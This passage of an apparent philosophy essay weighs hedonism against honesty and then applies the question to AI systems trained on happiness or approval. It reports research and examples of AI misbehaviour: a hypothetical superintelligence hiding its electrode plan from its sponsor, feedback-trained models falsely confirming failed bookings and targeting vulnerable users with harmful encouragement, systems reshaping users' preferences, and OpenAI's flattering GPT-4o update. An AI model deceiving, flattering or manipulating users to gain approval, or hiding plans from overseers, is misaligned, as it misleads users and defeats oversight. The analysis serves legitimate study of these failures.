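In De Lazari-Radek and Singer's most sympathetic case, a deserter facing life in prison begs his general to spare him for the sake of his two small children. Only one or two people know about the desertion, and the general can trust them. He posts the man behind the lines, orders him to say nothing and has the records destroyed. If soldiers learned that young fathers could desert without punishment, the army would fight less well. As long as nobody else finds out, the children keep their father and the army is no weaker.

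De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that the general isn't making an exception for himself, because he can consistently allow any other general to do the same in similar circumstances, if "similar" includes being able to keep it secret. That seems right, but it works better for a single pardon than for a policy. Suppose each pardon has a 2 per cent chance of leaking. After 50 pardons, the chance that at least one has leaked is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. A maximiser that lies whenever a lie would please people runs the same growing risk as a general who pardons every young father.

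They also accept that a surgeon would be right to kill one patient secretly and use his organs to save four others, if secrecy were perfect and the surgeon would never be tempted to repeat it in riskier cases. They add that in the real world it is probably best to tell doctors, both privately and publicly, that they must never consider killing a patient for his organs.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer advise being open most of the time. A society works better when people share a moral code and can rely on each other to follow it. Open discussion exposes mistakes, elites find it easy to justify their own privileges, and adults can't teach children a secret morality without creating such an elite. A hedonist can use all these reasons, because each is about effects on people's happiness. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also mention people's wish for honesty, which a lie frustrates even if it is never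 detected, but they point out that a hedonist like Sidgwick can't count that frustration as a harm.

Someone who defends secrecy in print also gives others reason to doubt the moderate views they express, as Singer may have found. One example in the paper is a consequentialist who believes people ought to give far more than 10 per cent of their income to the poor, but publicly urges them to give only 10 per cent because asking for more would put them off. The economist Bryan Caplan reports in *Singer and the Noble Lie* that Singer recommended roughly 10 per cent when the two of them debated. After reading the paper, Caplan decided it was "all but certain" that Singer was only pretending to be moderate. Caplan has no direct evidence of insincerity, and one of his readers thought that Singer had simply changed his emphasis.

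### Whether hedonism defeats itself

Williams thought that utilitarianism could be self-defeating. If it is true, people may well be better off not believing it. If it is false, it is certainly better that they don't believe it. So either way, it is better that people don't believe it. Eggleston answers that "better" changes its meaning. In the first case it means that disbelief has good effects, and in the second that disbelief is correct.

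In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if it implies that people should believe some other theory instead. Being self-effacing doesn't make a theory fail by its own standard. A theory that aims at happiness, rather than at being believed, would fail by that standard if people who followed it correctly ended up with less happiness than they could have had. Happiness can still be the right aim even if people reach it better by not believing the theory, just as someone can need sleep even if she falls asleep more easily by not thinking about it.

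Hedonism about value is neither self-effacing nor a failure by its own standard, because it is not a rule for action. But it could be self-effacing for some people when combined with the rule that one should maximise pleasure. Suppose a nurse who considers honesty sacred never lies, while a nurse who considers it a means to pleasure gives in to the temptation to lie five times a year, reducing pleasure by 5 units each time. Other things being equal, each nurse who comes to think honesty sacred adds 25 units a year. People can't change such beliefs at will, as Eggleston observes, but schools, churches and therapists can change them gradually.

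If a nurse can understand that honesty is a means to pleasure and still never lie, nobody needs to hide that from her. Cholbi calls this kind of theory indirect. Under it, people should deliberate by simple rules, but they can know the reason for them. Even if some people would do better not knowing, it is unlikely that everyone would. De Lazari-Radek and Singer, for example, mention Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick as utilitarians who improved the world.

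The combined view doesn't fail by its own standard in the case of a single person. Someone who always picked the option with the most expected pleasure couldn't have expected more from any other choice, and someone who tries to do so and miscalculates hasn't followed the rule. (Several maximisers might still do worse separately than together, for example if each stays away from a sick friend because she expects the others to visit.)

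A hedonic maximiser may have to hide its policy, but this doesn't show that hedonism is false. A maximiser would even stop being one if it could make itself value honesty for its own sake and this brought more pleasure than lying in secret. After that change, it would have no policy left to hide.

### Hedonists who don't deceive

Someone can accept hedonism about value without becoming a maximiser, for example by following a fixed rule of honesty because having the rule produces good results. Brad Hooker is a rule-consequentialist, who judges acts by the moral code whose general acceptance would have the best results. His *Publicity in morality* (2010) defends the view that moral rules must be suitable for public acceptance against criticism from de Lazari-Radek and Singer. A hedonist could borrow Hooker's approach and measure the results in pleasure. A comforting lie could then be wrong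 even if it would bring more pleasure than the truth, because a code that permitted such lies would do harm once everyone knew about it.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer discuss Hooker's imaginary society, in which a million people understand only very simple rules and one genius could do more good by following complicated ones. Hooker says the genius should still follow the simple rules, unless doing so would lead to disaster.

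De Lazari-Radek and Singer put the genius in an army that can defend the country only if every soldier holds his position until ordered to retreat. When the enemy attacks, he correctly sees that resistance is useless and runs away. A television crew then asks him why. If he says he was avoiding a disaster, other soldiers will start making exceptions for themselves and the country may fall, so he has to lie. So Hooker's exception for disasters still allows some secrecy. It wouldn't permit a doctor to tell comforting lies every day, although de Lazari-Radek and Singer think governments could use it often.

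Another way is to accept a moral constraint against deception that doesn't depend on what is valuable. Eggleston describes a Kantian version, on which you may act on a principle only if you could justify it to each person face to face. You can't do that with someone you are deceiving. A hedonist can accept this constraint, because her theory of value only ranks outcomes.

Such a constraint differs from the belief that deception is bad in itself. If deception were merely bad, telling one lie to prevent five others might be worthwhile, but a strict constraint forbids it. The constraint can also reduce pleasure, as when the wife in the earlier example asks point-blank about her husband and an honest answer leaves her 30 units worse off than a lie would. Critics will ask why a hedonist, who thinks only pleasure is good, should accept this. The hedonist can reply that the wife has a right to an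 honest answer, which isn't a claim about how good the answer will be for her. This reply is consistent with hedonism, but hedonism doesn't support it, so the right needs some other justification.

Someone who never lies but sometimes keeps quiet would at least not need to hide that policy, because it can still work when people know about it.

### Agreeing to be deceived and forgetting it

Consent might let an honest person provide some of the pleasure that only deception can bring. A magician's audience pays to be fooled and can leave at any time. The guest of honour at a surprise party usually hasn't agreed to be deceived, but she finds out the same evening, and her friends can reasonably expect her to be glad. Everyone knows that people lie about surprise parties, but the lies still work because friends who say they are busy on someone's birthday are usually telling the truth.

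Consent to a lasting illusion is harder. Suppose a woman is about to have a scan for an untreatable illness, and there is an even chance that she has it. She puts her affairs in order, then asks her doctor to tell her that she is healthy if the result is bad. She also asks for a drug that will make her forget this request, whatever the scan shows. On the earlier figures, silence would give her 0.71 units of pleasure, while this arrangement gives her 1 with either result. She knows fairly well what she is choosing, because it will feel like being told that she is healthy. The scan shows that she is ill, and the doctor does as she asked.

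The doctor has still deceived and manipulated her, because she no longer knows what is happening, even though she planned it herself. Her consent affects only whether this is wrong. Like an anaesthetised patient during an operation, she can't withdraw her consent, but unlike that patient, she is awake and asking questions.

Suppose three weeks later the woman asks, "Is there anything you haven't told me?" She may be withdrawing her consent without knowing it, or this may be the question she wanted the doctor to answer with a lie. If she had said beforehand, "Don't tell me, even if I beg you," the doctor would have to choose between her earlier wish and her present one. People can ordinarily change their minds about such things, which is a reason to follow the present wish. But she doesn't know about the earlier wish, and the doctor can't remind her of it without revealing the result.

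Her consent would carry more weight if the deception ended on an agreed date, or if she gave her sister a signed copy of the request and the power to end the deception. The copy matters because a woman who has forgotten agreeing can't tell whether she ever did. Without a record, a doctor caught lying could tell any patient that she had asked to be deceived. A hedonic maximiser would tell her this whenever it soothed her, whether or not it was true, and would value her real consent only for its effects on pleasure.

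Forgetting the conversation may not be enough either. If she remembers that she is the sort of person who would make that request, she will wonder whether she has. If she thinks the chance is one half, she will be only 67 per cent confident that she is healthy after hearing good news from the doctor, just as if she suspected the doctor of lying to everyone. She would also have to forget how she feels about bad news to be fully comforted.

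## AI systems that aim at human happiness

An AI system built to make people happy needs a way to measure their happiness. A doctor who agrees to deceive a patient has at least talked to her first and can see how she takes the news, but the system will pursue whatever its measure picks up. This may not be happiness, and a falsehood may raise the measure more easily than the truth.

### Early proposals and their flaws

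In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested that machines should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and that designers should use that happiness as the machines' reward. By 2008 he had changed the target to long-term life satisfaction. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard admitted that the idea was mistaken. He rejected a critic's claim that such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, but accepted a different objection, that a machine rewarded for satisfying people could alter them to make them easier to satisfy.

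The best-known examples come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to a summary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, a machine told to make us smile might paralyse our faces. If its instructions ruled out touching the facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. A machine told to make us happy could put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres and leave them on. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) adds that no programming language has a built-in term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it ultimately in terms of mathematical operators and memory addresses.

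*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, describes a machine whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being good company and making money. Once it is clever enough, it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more reliable. It might hide this plan until the sponsor could no longer stop it.

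The electrodes produce pleasure whatever the sponsor believes, but the machine still has to hide its plan from him because he would object. A maximiser that could produce pleasure directly would therefore have a reason to deceive people beforehand, unless they agreed to the treatment or couldn't prevent it.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, tries to repair his proposal by rating futures according to people's present values. Let *u*(*t*, *h*) be the value, from 0 to 1, that a woman gives to a possible future *h* if we ask her at time *t*. The faulty design maximises *u*(later, *h*), which the machine can raise by changing her. The repaired design maximises *u*(now, *h*), and nothing the machine does later can affect what she values now. To find her rating, the machine builds a detailed model of her and lets the model explore a simulation of the future. It combines the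 ratings of everyone alive at the start, so creating new people who are easy to please would not raise the combined rating.

This would rule out many comforting lies. A wife could give a low rating to a future in which her husband is unfaithful and a machine hides it from her, even though she would be perfectly happy in it. Her wish not to be deceived would count, as it does on Parfit's Success Theory. But in Hibbard's design the simulation shows only a short stretch at the end of the imagined future. If she sees herself laughing at breakfast, she may approve without learning that she has been deceived.

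Hibbard concedes that the design is extremely intrusive, because the machine needs enough information about everyone to predict their ratings. He also calls it manipulative, and expects the manipulation to be subtle if people dislike the overt kind. He wants the machine to relearn people's values regularly, so that it doesn't keep serving the prejudices of a past century. After the first update, though, it would be learning from people it had already influenced.

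### What developers reward instead

Developers of chat assistants no longer have to define happiness in code, because they can train a system on examples and scores. In reinforcement learning, a system produces many outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that this makes the system much like a hedonistic act utilitarian, with reward in place of pleasure. The comparison fits the structure of the method, but reward is a number, and designers decide what earns it. If they rewarded only true statements, they would not be training the system to maximise pleasure.

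In practice developers combine several scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's rules, and whether users like them. Users' ratings come closest to measuring pleasure, but they measure approval. A patient may approve of a doctor who told her something dreadful, because she is glad to know. A system trained on her ratings could therefore be more honest with her than one that maximised her pleasure.

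Training AI systems to win approval can also reward pleasing falsehoods. Paid raters can't check everything they read, and *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which training on human ratings led language models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions. Ordinary users often rate a conversation before they have acted on the advice in it. Recommender systems, which choose videos or news stories, usually count clicks or other signs of engagement, so a misleading headline counts as a success even if the story then disappoints the reader. Engagement is also an unreliable measure of pleasure because people, like the rats in the electrode experiments, can keep coming back for more without enjoying it much.

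### How ratings can teach a system to lie

Suppose an assistant tries to book flights for users, but the booking software fails and users can't see the failure. An honest report of the error gets a thumbs-up 20 per cent of the time, while "you're booked" gets one 80 per cent of the time, because the user believes it. At first the assistant makes this false claim in only 1 per cent of conversations, more or less by accident.

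In 10,000 conversations, users give a thumbs-up to 80 of the 100 lies and 1,980 of the 9,900 honest reports. If the developers train the next version to imitate only the approved replies, it will lie in 80 out of 2,060 cases, or 3.9 per cent. Each further round multiplies the odds of a lie by four, so the share rises to 14 per cent, then 39, then 72. Nobody asked for a lie, and the developers may see only that users are getting happier.

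Williams and colleagues tested something close to this. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and had it converse with simulated users played by other language models. They used four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings in total. After each round, they used the conversations with especially good or bad feedback to train the next version.

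Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking task, the model learned to report failed bookings as successful. When acting as a therapist, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. It left out the harms when users asked whether to try something like smoking, and it came to agree with even extreme political opinions.

In these first experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy conversations with a mixture of users. Even when only 2 per cent rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them from their background details and give them that encouragement, while still giving everyone else sound advice. The vulnerable users' profiles often hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but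 the effect didn't rely on those hints.

A system can gain more approval by targeting vulnerable users with encouragement and giving everyone else sound advice. As a hypothetical example, suppose 200 of 10,000 users are vulnerable, and they approve of encouragement 90 per cent of the time and of sound advice 30 per cent. The other 9,800 approve of encouragement 10 per cent of the time and of sound advice 70 per cent.

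| Policy | Approvals from vulnerable users | Approvals from the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 60 | 6,860 | 6,920 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Encouragement for vulnerable users only | 180 | 6,860 | 7,040 |

Targeting vulnerable users adds less than 2 per cent to the total, but training can still produce it. A developer who looked only at average behaviour would hardly notice it. Williams and colleagues trained a model with 2 per cent vulnerable users, and it scored the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before training.

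Mixing in examples of safe behaviour, which made up as much as three quarters of the training data in some runs, did little to prevent the problem and made the model look better on the tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some tasks. In the booking task it stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant then learned a less obvious form of manipulation. It talked people out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

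When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying to a vulnerable user, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful reply as good for that user. They treat this text with caution, since it may not reflect how the model really arrives at its answer. Still, it is striking that training on approval alone produced the same excuses people make for well-meant lies.

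The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products. All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some behaved implausibly. In the advice task, for example, users who did the harmful thing then had a good experience and gave higher ratings. The models were also small and dated from 2024, although the pattern reappeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

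### When a system can change what people want

A system can also earn higher ratings by changing the person who gives them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. If the assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health might work better than nagging her. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt, and she is truly satisfied.

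Their simplest example has numbers. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would rate being shown one at −100. Once he has seen one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each further one at +100. If the system leaves him alone, he goes back to his old self. Let us say that leaving him alone scores 0. Showing him conspiracy theories for *H* steps then scores

−100 + 100(*H* − 1),

which is −100 for one step, 0 for two and 100 for three. Over ten steps it is 800. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him whenever it looks more than two steps ahead.

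Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases in which a person can change once, permanently. If her average rating after the change would be higher than any the system could get without changing her, then over a long enough period the system will get higher ratings overall by changing her. This holds however unpleasant the change is, because it happens only once and the higher ratings continue.

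No single planning horizon prevents both Bob's problem and clickbait. A system that looks only a short way ahead would be safer for Bob, but it would have a reason to use clickbait, which raises ratings today and lowers them later, when people stop trusting the recommendations. A system that looks further ahead will avoid clickbait, which is partly why YouTube tried longer horizons.

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight possible aims for a system whose users can change, and find something wrong with all of them.

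| What the system aims at | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Her ratings at each moment | It pays to change her if her later ratings rise enough |
| Her rating of everything at the end | Any influence that leaves her pleased counts as a success |
| Her ratings by the standards she started with | It may hold her to wishes she has outgrown |
| Her ratings as they would have developed without the system | It can't help her develop better than she would have alone |
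| Her ratings at each moment, with no influence on how they develop | It may be able to do very little |
| Her rating of the next step only | Tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| Her ratings by one standard that the designer has chosen | Somebody has to decide which standard is right |
| Results that every version of her prefers to having no system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The third aim is essentially Hibbard's repair. It protects Bob if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories, but if he starts out as a believer, the system will keep him one. It can also make someone miserable, as in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit. Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimised for his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him at it.

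If the ratings measure pleasure, the first aim in the table is hedonism, and a hedonist would conclude that Bob is better off as a contented conspiracy theorist, provided that his beliefs do no harm elsewhere. Carroll and colleagues find that result objectionable. A hedonist would have to say that their discomfort, like most people's reaction to the experience machine, is a poor guide to what is good for a person.

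### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its assistant ChatGPT, and then withdrew the new version, which pleased people too much. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By OpenAI's own account, the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and restored the earlier version over the following two days.

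The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, which had each looked useful on their own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping flattery in check. For example, if a flattering reply loses 5 points for quality and gains 3 for approval, training discourages it. If the developers then double the weight on approval, the reply gains 6 points instead of 3 and training favours it, even though nobody has decided that quality matters less.

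Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, though none measured flattery, and the small group of users who had tried the new version liked it. OpenAI sided with the users and released it. This is the company's own early explanation of its mistake, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of other changes, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. Still, as in the simulated experiments, the measure of success rose while the behaviour got worse.

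OpenAI said in its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should reduce flattery that people come to regret, but it wouldn't discourage a falsehood they never discover, or a change that leaves them contented, like Alice's. Hibbard had already tried long-term satisfaction as a target and gave it up in 2012.

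### What flattery does to people's judgement

The users in OpenAI's trial may have been right that they enjoyed the new version. But even by a hedonist's standard, whether it was good for them depends on what happened after their conversations ended.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied people who ask an assistant about a quarrel. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done. When users asked for general advice, the models endorsed their actions 47 per cent more than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them. The gap is large, though the human verdicts probably reflect American norms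 and a popular vote can be mistaken.

The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict, imagined themselves as the person Reddit users had blamed, and read either a flattering or a critical reply. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with an assistant for eight rounds. The researchers had set up the assistant either to endorse the user's actions about as often as commercial models do or to avoid flattery. Participants in both experiments then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

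| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of flattery on belief that one was right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Effect of flattery on willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, people rated the flattering replies about 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the study under the same title in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They again found that a single flattering conversation made people less willing to take responsibility.

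The flattering assistant didn't have to say anything false. It could tell a woman who skipped her sister's wedding that her feelings make sense, because whether she was right to skip it isn't a plain matter of fact. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's perspective. If this omission explains part of the effect, it resembles misleading someone with true statements.

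The participants answered straight after the conversation, so the experiments measured what they intended to do, but not whether they apologised or how they felt a month later. For a hedonist, whether flattery is worthwhile depends on those later feelings. Suppose flattery gives a woman 1 extra unit of pleasure this evening but makes her 10 percentage points less likely to make up with her sister, which would give her 30 units over the next few years. The flattery reduces her expected later pleasure by 3 units, leaving her 2 units worse off overall. A rating collected this evening would reflect only the unit she gained.

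Suppose the sister is difficult to get along with, so that reconciling would be worth only 5 units. The expected loss would then be half a unit, and the flattery would be worth it. An assistant that aimed only at the woman's pleasure would therefore need to know a good deal about the sister before it chose its words. One that aimed at everybody's pleasure would also have to count the sister's, and a thumbs-up provides none of this information.

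### When the machine already knows the answer

The woman at the chessboard no longer needs a friend who knows the solution, because a program on her phone can find it. She can put the phone away, but researchers would find it harder to ignore a program that could solve the problems in their whole field.

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, worries that machines could make all the remaining intellectual discoveries. He grew up thinking that making a discovery was one way for a life to go well, but discoveries are scarce, because nobody can be the first to see what someone else has already seen. If they do, every human researcher will be in the position of Robert Falcon Scott, who reached the South Pole a month after Roald Amundsen and was devastated to find Amundsen's flag there.

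Lederman argues that the loss is smaller than it looks. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think Fleming's life had gone any worse, because he still saved all those people. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters because of what it brings about, which may be the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself or the solution to a practical problem.

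Yudkowsky's aliens served much the same purpose. But a machine can tell us the answer, and Lederman's third item gives it a strong reason to do so. Suppose a drug would prevent 1,000 units of suffering a day, and a team of chemists would get 10,000 units of joy from discovering the formula themselves. If the machine withheld the formula for their sake, the suffering it failed to prevent would outweigh their joy after ten days. Withholding an answer with no practical use, such as the solution to a chess problem, would do no such harm.

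An AI system can often publish an answer without mentioning it to a person who is still looking for it. This preserves her search and the moment of discovery, but not the belief that she was first. To preserve that belief as well, a system that maximises pleasure might keep a proof secret, let a mathematician find it and let her announce it as new.

People can enjoy some pursuits even when they know there is an easier way, so nothing needs to be hidden from them. Lederman takes this idea from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who wrote in 1976 about "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Suits called these games, but Lederman prefers "artificial projects" because they include running a marathon, learning a piece on the piano and walking to the South Pole.

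Other pleasures depend on being needed, and a capable machine threatens these more. According to Lederman, Bostrom's later book *Deep Utopia* suggests that loving parents might even give up raising their own children if a robot would be more patient and a better teacher. Lederman isn't sure, because the value of looking after each other in small ways may outweigh doing it less well. If a father enjoys being the only one who can get the baby to sleep, a hedonic maximiser could instead have the robot pretend to be bad at it.

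### Who may ask a system to withhold an answer

An AI tutor that withholds answers openly is the easiest case to defend. When a pupil asks for help with an equation, the tutor says that it knows the answer but will start with a hint so that she can work out the rest herself. It would deceive her only if it pretended to be stuck, perhaps to make her feel better.

It matters who wanted the answer withheld. If the pupil asked for hints herself, she can change her mind and get the answer immediately. If her teacher set the rule, she can't cancel it, but she can know that it exists and why. A company might also tell its tutor to spread answers over more messages to keep pupils in the app longer. Even if the tutor openly withheld the answers, it would be manipulating pupils who thought the delay was for their benefit.

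A system could also withhold something without being asked to. It can usually avoid this difficulty by asking, "I think I can see the solution. Do you want it?" The question tells the user that there is a solution, but a similar remark was all that the young Claude Shannon needed to finish his jigsaw. Asking doesn't work for bad news, because a patient who hears "I have noticed something in your scan. Do you want to know what it is?" has already learned most of it. Her assistant would have to ask before it looked at the scan.

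Training on ratings would tend to make the good tutor worse. At eleven at night, a pupil with homework due is likely to give a thumbs-down to a hint and a thumbs-up to the answer. After a few rounds of training like those in the flight-booking example, the tutor would give answers instead of hints. A developer who wanted to keep the hints would need another measure, such as whether the pupil can solve a similar equation next week, and would have to accept lower ratings in the meantime.

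### Rules of honesty and what they rest on

OpenAI publishes rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. According to the company's 2025 statements, the document's principles include honesty and transparency, and it explicitly discourages flattery. That rule was already in place when OpenAI released the flattering update, but the rewards in training encouraged flattery, and no test before the release checked whether the model followed the rule.

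OpenAI responded partly by changing how much honesty counts. When honesty is one score among several in training, enough approval can outweigh it, just as enough pleasure can outweigh Feldman's discount on false pleasures. The company now says problems such as deception can block a model's release even if users like it in trials. Such a block works more like a constraint, since no amount of approval can make up for what it forbids. Roff similarly suggests that designers look to constraints on what a system may do, as philosophers have used constraints to try to limit the worst results of utilitarianism.

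A hedonist could support a rule against AI assistants lying for the reasons that Mill and Sidgwick gave. An assistant with hundreds of millions of users would tell many of them the same kinds of comforting lies, so the discovery of one lie could damage every user's trust, and its developers can't check each case. Someone who thinks that people have a right to the truth could support the same rule. But only the hedonist's reasons weaken as a system gets better at lying, so the two would disagree about a system that made everyone happier by telling lies that nobody ever discovered.

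They could also disagree about what to do when a user asks for flattery. OpenAI has said it wants people to be able to choose among several personalities for ChatGPT. If a woman picks one that always takes her side, she has agreed to it much as a magician's audience agrees to be fooled. The experiments on flattery don't show whether flattery she had chosen would still affect her judgement. She may later forget that she chose it and think her assistant simply agrees with her, but she can look it up in the settings, unlike the patient who had her own request erased.
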